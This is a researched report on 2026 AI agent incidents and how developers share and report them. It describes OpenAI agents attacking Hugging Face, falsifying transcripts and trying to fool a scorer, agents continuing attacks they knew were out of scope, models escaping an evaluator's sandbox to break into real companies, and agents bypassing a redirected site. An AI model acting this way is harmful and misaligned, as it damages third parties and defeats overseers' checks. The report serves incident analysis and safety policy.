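Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for data. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

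Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the question about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, a longer period than Forlini reported, but virtually all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could therefore learn a good deal about the agents' circumstances and reasoning but very little about system factors. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

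OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed no more than thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

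The investigators' evidence changed greatly between visits. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete this set was, the investigators drew a random sample of messages from the main message board. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to agents in this larger set, six of them with less certainty. They also had a copy of the board, with over 70,000 messages and files.

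The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls whose recorded command or output was false. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They would have missed the falsification if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned. The return visits depended on OpenAI's invitation, which is one reason some people want compulsory investigations.

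The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these AI analysts left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the attacking agents were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators admit that they cannot rule out deliberate deception by their analysts. They could not have covered so much material in six days without AI help, however. Their counts of messages and agents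 are more reliable than the summaries of agents' goals, because they could partly check the counts by sampling.

Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for the disclosure, but readers cannot tell which sentences these considerations changed, so the report's tone and emphasis are weaker evidence than its findings.

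### What the agents were looking for

In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the specified weakness. OpenAI had set up no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they already had.

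Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool a check that did not exist. Some built easier versions of the target programs and tried to substitute them, while others tried to falsify transcripts or interfere with the grading. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents were looking for records that would show how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their own task had no solution.

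This corrects the emphasis of OpenAI's technical report, which says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The AI analysts examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. They found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and they add that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another's transcript for what it revealed about scoring.

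If OpenAI had protected the answer keys better, much of the agents' motive would have remained, because many wanted to understand how the test was scored. Explaining the scoring to them might have spared Hugging Face, but they could then have cheated at once with the flags they had, which would have made the test results worthless.

The inquiry also found that agents that recognised a limit rarely respected it. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Far more often, agents noted that the attack was out of scope and continued. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

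### Did unsolvable tasks cause the attack?

OpenAI published a figure that seems to identify a cause. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI does not give the number of tasks discussed, but the comparison does not require it. If the number is D, agents discussed 0.93 × D of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07 × D of the 700 others. Dividing one rate by the other removes D:

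(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a task that some model had solved. If D were 100, agents would have discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved tasks (1%). Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51.

Such a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap fits both reports' view that agents began to probe their surroundings when they could not complete a task in the intended way. But part of it would exist whatever the cause, because an agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask for help. The ratio is also based on counts of the tasks agents discussed, so it does not measure how likely an agent was to join the attack.

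Unsolvable tasks may have mattered mainly because they prolonged the runs. Agents probably worked longer on them, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. If run length was the main factor, a tighter time limit could have prevented much of the trouble without changing the tasks.

An unsolved task is also not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 tasks or more, cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Models may have "solved" some of these tasks by other means, since OpenAI's scoring did not check the method. That could explain why the estimate differs from the number of unsolved tasks.

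A developer could test whether unsolvable tasks cause agents to probe by taking tasks that models can solve, making a randomly chosen half unsolvable, and running both halves with the same time limit in a properly closed environment. Even a clear result would establish only one contributing cause, because agents given the same tasks could not have reached Hugging Face by this route without the flaws in the package server.

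### Replaying the case with one change

Investigators can sometimes test a suspected cause or remedy by running the case again with one condition changed, which is called counterfactual replay. OpenAI did this after the incident, using a new evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the simple system prompts it uses when testing research models with the system prompt and scaffolding of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the commercial setup could reduce the behaviour more than 100-fold.

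Because the comparison has a baseline, it is better evidence than a guess about what would have happened. But OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and it had locked away the research model that drove the attack. If it tested a different model, the result may not hold for the one that failed. The incident also involved about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages for days, and a model that behaves well alone might still join an attack that hundreds of others have started.

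Running a new safeguard over the old transcripts takes fewer resources than rerunning the agents. OpenAI did this with its auto-review system, in which a second model examines risky actions before they take effect. In each transcript OpenAI tested, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This too is a claim about a replay, though OpenAI does not describe how it reached the result.

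Investigators can replay old transcripts to learn whether an alarm would have sounded, but not what would have happened next, because the recorded agents were not reacting to the new safeguard. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, so a blocked agent might well have tried something else. The people who received the alarm would also have had to stop the run, which the on-call staff on 27 June saw no need to do.

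A test built after the event can also make a remedy look much more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tries ten versions of a monitor, each with an independent 20% chance of catching any new kind of failure. The chance that at least one of them catches the known case is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The developer keeps that version and truthfully reports that it would have caught the incident, but its chance of catching the next new kind of failure is still 20%.

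A fairer test would settle the monitor's design first, then try it on cases its designers had not used, such as the break-in Anthropic found in its transcripts from January. It would also apply the monitor to several weeks of ordinary runs to count false alarms.

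## What does informal knowledge sharing pass on, and where does it break down?

A developer that wants to test its monitor on an unfamiliar failure may have to get the case from a competitor. In 2026, developers learned about each other's failures mostly through informal knowledge sharing, meaning conversations, posts, voluntary reports and staff changing jobs. They had no duty to share and no fixed format for doing so.

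Informal sharing can be very fast. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and nine days later Anthropic had searched its own test records and published what it found. Nobody had to agree on a form or a threshold first. People also tell colleagues things they would never put in a report. A tester who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had no number to show a release committee, but could easily have mentioned it to a friend at another company.

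Conversation and joint work also pass on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can use and demonstrate but have not written down.

### What laser builders could not learn from paper

The sociologist Harry Collins showed in *The TEA Set* (1974) how much a good written description can leave out. He studied laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, its parts were cheap, and articles describing it soon appeared.

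Collins visited laboratories in Britain and North America and asked who had tried to build the laser, where they had got their information and whether their laser worked. He found that several had tried using only written sources, including unpublished internal reports, and none had succeeded. Learning from a go-between who had never built one did not help either. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had a working laser, though some groups failed even with that help.

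He later described one reason. A wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, but the early builders did not know that its length mattered. Those who copied the layout of a working laser got a short wire without thinking about it, while those who worked from a circuit diagram could easily make it too long, because circuit diagrams don't show wire length.

Collins studied only a few laboratories, and those with friends in a successful group may have been better equipped in other ways. But he counted failures as well as successes, and success was easy to judge because a laser either produces a powerful beam or does not. He also found that personal contact does not guarantee openness, since some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

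Running a dangerous test on an AI agent probably also takes unwritten skill, such as knowing which alerts are normal during a hacking exercise. But a sandbox gives no such clear sign of success, because a flawed one looks the same as a secure one until an agent gets out. A developer that has copied a rival's practice badly may therefore not find out for months.

### Two warnings that did not arrive

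On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for the approach to Washington's Dulles airport while it was still about 44 miles away. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. The captain had noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew decided the clearance let them go lower. The aircraft hit a mountainside in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

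Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the high ground. They told United, which had recently set up an anonymous reporting scheme, and it warned only its own pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, regretted that nobody had reported and examined the near miss openly enough for the warning to reach other airlines. Within two years NASA was running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes such reports from pilots at any airline.

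Better communication between airlines might not have been enough. The Board also found that the Federal Aviation Administration had known for several years that pilots and controllers understood these clearances differently, but had not resolved the confusion.

In the nuclear case, the warning did not even leave the company that wrote it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve in the cooling system of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open and let water escape. The operators relied on a gauge that measured the water in one tank. Its reading rose even while the reactor was losing water, so they concluded there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged.

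On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor was from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators misread the same sign. This reactor had been running at 97% power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny traced what happened to the lesson in the eighteen months between. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested that the company tell its customers not to stop the pumps too early. A colleague in another department disagreed. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the company's emergency cooling analysis, warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Others worried that his proposed instruction might overfill the system with water.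 They passed the question to another department, and it was still unsettled when Three Mile Island failed. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also described the likely operator error in January 1978, but the agency did not tell the plants.

United had turned its lesson into an instruction, so a wider mailing list could have brought it to TWA's pilots. Babcock & Wilcox could already reach every plant that needed to know, but nobody there was responsible for deciding, by a set date, which of its engineers was right.

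### Channels between AI developers

Public posts reach the most people, and an outsider can write one without a developer's permission. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May 2026. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this, the theft of a user's credential, but The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that other researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI passed his findings to Hugging Face privately. The newspaper adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

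Outside researchers can find only what agents leave on the open internet, though that can be a lot. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) describes at least ten websites where agents linked to OpenAI had left messages for one another, including a chemistry wiki and the personal sites of two Polish tech workers. But the researchers could not see the training runs that sent the agents there.

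A system card is a document published with a new model that describes its tests and known risks. Anyone can read it, but the developer decides what goes in. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including the card for GPT-6 Astra. He gave his bluntest judgement, that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in an essay after he had resigned. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes the essay at length and finds that the Astra card is also alarming for anyone who reads it closely. It is hard to tell how rivals use these cards, because companies seldom say that a competitor's card changed their practice.

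Developers have also tested one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran alignment tests on models the other had released, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found some degree of sycophancy in every model it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3. The exchange gave each company findings from testers whose habits differed from its own. But it covered only released models, and the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never released, which a swap on the same terms would not have covered.

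Staff moves come closest to what Collins studied. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable models, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. Someone in his position is not allowed to take documents and usually has a duty of confidentiality, but keeps a sense of what a bad training run looks like. The evidence that such moves spread safety practice is still anecdotal. Collins's method would suit this question. Researchers would ask each laboratory how it learned to run a given test, whom it learned from and whether the test works.

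The most organised channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first phase. Governments, outside evaluators and companies like Hugging Face did not. Members share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards;
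- threats, meaning people or methods that aim at unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or preparing for incidents. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that work on these problems, while vague mandates give them too much material they can't use. It reported in May 2026 that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gave no examples or figures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many warnings members shared or whether any of them prevented an incident.

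The narrow scope is also a drawback when an outside evaluator sets up a test badly, because none of the Forum's three categories clearly covers faults in the test environment. Such a fault affected four of the six members in the spring of 2026.

### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular is a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In the spring of 2026, models from four developers got onto the open internet during its tests and broke into real systems.

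| Disclosure (2026) | Developer | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations in a total of six runs |
| By 5 August | OpenAI | Attacked a real website that had the same name as the invented target |
| 5 August | Meta | Exploited a weakness in another company's service |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies with passwords that it had guessed or found in public |

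The companies agree on the main condition. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic attributing the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and OpenAI describing a misconfigured environment that let its models reach the public internet. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told them that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. After Google's confirmation, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had attributed all four developers' cases to the same issue.

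Anthropic and Meta agree less about who was responsible. Anthropic describes a "misunderstanding," which implies two parties, while Meta attributes the problem to a "misconfiguration by Irregular." The remedy depends on which account is right. If Irregular made a mistake, it can correct the setting. If the developer and the evaluator each thought the other was checking the connection, every developer that uses an outside evaluator should find out who is checking it.

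Constantin goes a little too far in concluding that the episode is about managing a supplier rather than about what the models can do. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. Models from four developers, with different training, did so in the same faulty environment, which suggests that the tendency does not come from one company's methods. These cases are little help in estimating how common the tendency is. Anthropic's six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of the 141,006 it reviewed, but most of the others may have offered no real system to attack. Calculating a useful rate would require knowing how many runs in this scenario reached the internet and did no harm.

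The first public report of the shared fault came about because OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, had disclosed a different one. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, but it is unclear whether Anthropic alerted Irregular or Irregular alerted Anthropic. It is also unclear when the problem began. Constantin dates the break-ins to May, but Willison puts Anthropic's earliest in April. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's fourth case, from January, also arose in an outside evaluator's environment.

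Irregular and Babcock & Wilcox were both suppliers that knew of a fault affecting several customers, but Irregular did better in one respect because it told its customers. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular had also fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure, so the later silence did not leave this particular problem unfixed.

The public had to wait much longer. Google confirmed its break-ins 50 days after Anthropic and between 16 and 20 weeks after they happened. The Associated Press notes that it did so only after The Wall Street Journal had made inquiries. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson for Irregular, asked whether other clients were affected, could not "go into further details". Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. It has also explained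 that it held back its own report until all the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes, which meant that everyone else had to wait for the slowest customer before they could read it.

During those weeks, other developers and evaluators could follow Anthropic's advice to check their own records, but they could not know that all the cases came from one scenario. Many readers thought the cases were separate escapes. Anyone planning precautions on that basis might have paid for stronger sandboxes when they needed a cheaper test of whether their existing sandbox was connected to the internet.

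### Two accounts of one failure

In October 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden pages, tried to insert commands into the site's database and impersonated Epoch staff. Both organisations published reports on 13 November. The summary of Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and states that the agents accessed no private data.

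*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how, when Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, they twice worked out that it was a copy, found the real server's numerical address and went back to it. Other evaluators can use this part most directly. Redirecting a website's name does not block its numerical address, so an evaluator has to block the traffic itself. Trajectory also described its own organisational failure, a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get a site owner's informed consent before a test, monitor the test actively and report fully afterwards.

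This is voluntary sharing at its best, because the accounts came out two to six weeks after the events and each organisation could correct the other's version. Neely thinks each was careful because it was certain the other would publish. He gives no direct evidence of what either was thinking, and acknowledges that both had reputational reasons to be open.

Invented numbers can at least make his explanation precise. Suppose an evaluator loses 1 unit of reputation if it publishes its own failure, 4 if only the other side publishes, and none if both stay silent. If the other side publishes with probability p, staying silent loses the evaluator 4p units on average, so publishing is better when p is above 25%. When the other side is a research organisation that publishes for a living, p is close to 100%.

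Google's behaviour fits this account, since it confirmed its break-ins when a newspaper was already asking about them. Anthropic's fits less well. It published its three break-ins with no known threat of exposure and did not name the organisations affected. So a company may disclose break-ins without such pressure, but Trajectory's report is weak evidence that evaluators in general would do so.

The pressure also requires a victim who notices the attack, can find out who was behind it and is willing to speak. Epoch had staff who understand AI agents. But the false tip meant for the Philadelphia police was marked as spam and never forwarded to them, and the owner of a small wiki may never learn where the strange messages came from. In those cases the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

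OpenAI has tried to address this by contacting victims itself. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties and was publishing anonymised summaries. He adds that OpenAI leaves it partly to the victims to decide whether to disclose more, and complains that the news tends to come out on Friday afternoons. Anonymity may spare a victim embarrassment or a second attack, but an anonymous summary lacks the second account, from the other side, that made the November reports valuable.

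### Why companies hold back

Anything a company tells a competitor may later turn up in a lawsuit. Pardesi and Dey report that a group of Republican state attorneys general has asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action, or whether the police had been in touch, and none answered.

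The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It would prefer to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, and to share near misses and early signals through voluntary channels. The argument has some merit, because engineers speak less freely when a lawyer has to approve what they say. But the Forum's own members would have to do the reporting. If the separation were complete, six companies could know of a serious danger without the government knowing.

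Competition law is another worry. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information about prices, capacity or release dates can help them reach such agreements. Sharing technical details of a failure is much less risky. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. That statement was about attacks on computers, so it does not clearly cover an account of how a developer's own training led a model to misbehave. An agreement among rivals to delay their models until they had fixed a shared fault would be riskier still. The Forum says it built its legal arrangements to comply with competition law and protect intellectual property, which is one reason it limits what recipients may do with the information.

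Security is sometimes a good reason not to publish. OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw in the package server, and publishing it before the maker had a fix ready would have helped real attackers. The usual solution is to tell the maker first and publish later. The security argument is weak for most of the Irregular cases, because the models got in through poor passwords and entry points that required no password, methods attackers have known for decades.

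A developer can relax confidentiality for particular people. Anthropic agreed to let its staff share confidential information with METR during an independent investigation of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. It also agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. METR's investigators can ask an engineer about a hunch, and the engineer can answer without worrying about breaching a contract. Whether a competitor learns of the hunch still depends on what METR publishes.

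A company that admits a failure looks careless, but an account of how cleverly its model escaped can also read like an advertisement. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI kept a candid report on a misbehaving internal model off its official social media account because it feared that people would take the report for self-promotion. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made that complaint about Irregular's post, telling The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that there was "a lot of marketing spin" in it.

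Exact numbers would have helped ease the suspicion. Irregular wrote of "several" cases and "a handful", and argued that they were not materially separate incidents because they came from one evaluation scenario. That is a fair way to count for someone repairing the test environment, but the four developers' statements describe about eight victims, unless some overlap, and each victim had its own systems to check.

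## What do incident databases and reporting laws capture?

Irregular reported a "handful" of cases, while its customers' statements mention about eight victims. Both counts can be honest, because nobody had defined what counted as one case. Anyone who runs a collection of incidents has to define this in advance and record every case in the same way, so that readers can look for patterns that no single account contains.

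Pooled incident records can show that a failure recurs when no single developer's records do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure occurs once in a million agent runs and that ten developers each carry out 100,000 runs a year. Each developer has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure that year, and one that does will probably put it down to bad luck. The chance that any of the ten sees it at least twice is below 5%, but the chance that their pooled records contain at least two cases is about 26%. Analysts can also search pooled records for rare combinations of conditions. In Anthropic's break-ins, an open internet connection and telling the model that it was in a simulation might each have been harmless alone, and an analyst with many records could look for runs that had both.

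Trends are much harder to establish. The number of reports in a year depends on how much people use the systems, how often the systems fail per use, and what share of the failures somebody reports:

reports = uses × failure rate × share reported

An incident database gives only the number of reports. Calculating the failure rate also requires knowing how much the systems were used and what share of failures was reported. Suppose reports rise from 40 to 100 while use triples. If the share reported doubled over the same period, the failure rate fell by 58%. If the share halved, the failure rate rose by 67%.

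Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of incidents is reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which concluded that American aviation authorities hear of about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Developers of AI agents know how many runs took place but seldom publish the number, and outsiders can only guess what share of the failures they have heard about.

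### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA set up after the crash of TWA Flight 514, is the model that people most often propose for AI. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others use it to report hazards and mistakes, including their own. They send their reports to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cannot fine them or take away their licences. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency gave NASA this role because it expected people to report more freely to a third party that kept their names secret.

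Each report form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen the report within five working days, and one may telephone the sender to clarify a point. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to the sender, removes all identifying details from the report and destroys the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

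The stamped strip is valuable to the sender. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

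The FAA also promises not to use the reports themselves in enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude therefore has good reason to report it to NASA, whether or not anyone noticed.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to those who can. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 7,436 alerts from 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, or about one alert for every 278 reports. *CALLBACK*, NASA's monthly newsletter, gives a later total of more than 8,150. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by October. A single report was enough to prompt the alert because anyone could check the charts.

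Report counts are much less useful than the reports themselves. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but nobody concludes that flying became 22 times as dangerous. The annual total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft. According to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, people nevertheless wrongly treat the reports as a statistically valid sample.

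NASA also runs a version of its aviation reporting system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and that some later left because they thought it was ineffective. They expect similar problems in AI because developers compete fiercely and have almost no labour unions, which helped to run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes.

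Protection for people who report AI incidents would also need a different design from aviation's. Pilots fear losing their licences, but AI engineers have none and are more likely to worry about losing their jobs, breaching a confidentiality agreement or exposing their employer to a lawsuit. A regulator's promise not to impose fines would do little to ease these worries. Pilots also know what happened in the cockpit, whereas the only record of an AI agent breaking into a server may be a transcript that nobody has read. Even a scheme that led engineers to report everything they knew would have missed the January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

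### A database built from press reports

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and had no shared record of them. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide which to include. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in a July 2026 copy of the database. They describe it as media-derived, so an event usually has to attract public attention before it can be included.

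This works fairly well for deepfake fraud or a self-driving car that hits someone, because a victim may talk to a journalist, but badly for failures that a company notices and fixes in private. The false murder tip in the Philadelphia police's spam folder could not have entered the database before Anthropic disclosed it. Press reports also tend to describe the harm better than its cause, because journalists rarely see logs or system prompts. Wei and Heim find that independent databases often lack the details engineers need to prevent a repeat.

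McGregor (2026) concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments have not added their own records as he had hoped, and he mainly blames the law. Someone who sues a company for damages has to establish a harm, so their lawyers would want to obtain any candid list of harms the company kept. The legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

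He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements that do not increase liability. This might well stop a company from repeating its own mistakes. But a requirement such as "block traffic to numerical addresses" is hard to apply elsewhere without knowing what incident prompted it, and under his scheme both the requirement and the account of the incident may stay inside the company. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have decades of experience and face less political resistance. That would probably include the Hugging Face attack, but it would exclude the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which did not involve a break-in.

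### Two counts of what companies disclose

Chincholikar and Chawla examined whether companies also report incidents in the database to investors. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026, they could match 307 to 21 listed American companies. For each of these, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports the company filed over the following 12 months.

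| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general warnings about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Seven of the 307 incidents were recognisable in company disclosures. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the type of harm. Companies mostly disclosed incidents that had affected their accounts or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company that had relied on an algorithm to price the homes it bought, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with its driverless-taxi unit, Cruise.

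The researchers fixed their main analysis in advance. For 40 of the incidents where their search found no disclosure, they also read every relevant filing in full and found none. From this they calculate that the search probably missed disclosures for no more than about 7% of such incidents. Even at that limit, about nine in ten of the incidents would be absent from the filings.

All 307 incidents were already public, so the study measures whether companies repeat known incidents to investors and does not directly measure secret ones. Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would think important, and one harmful chatbot answer may not matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The study did not cover company blogs or earnings calls, where some incidents may have appeared. It also had to exclude 243 incidents at private companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both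 private during the period. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents.

Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specialises in AI, keeps the other count, a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that on 30 October 2026 the ledger held 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven incidents).

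This count comes from a vendor that benefits when customers worry about agents, and the percentages depend on Manifold's own judgement of what a full disclosure would contain. The 70-day median probably understates how long companies take to disclose incidents. The ledger leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed, and it could include a September incident by the end of October only if the company disclosed it fairly quickly. Adding the undisclosed incidents could only raise the median or leave it unchanged.

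Manifold's measurement also starts before the company knows about the incident, so its median combines delays in discovery with delays in notification, as the Medicare case did. The median does not show which delay the industry most needs to shorten.

### Who reports, to whom, what, and with what protection?

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine, dams and pesticides, to identify the decisions involved in designing one for AI.

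A reporting system needs reports from several kinds of people, because no single group sees every incident. Even where automated monitoring is in place, people report many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. People also tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European survey, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A user who has trouble with an AI product will probably write to the company that runs the app, so the developer of the underlying model may never hear of it.

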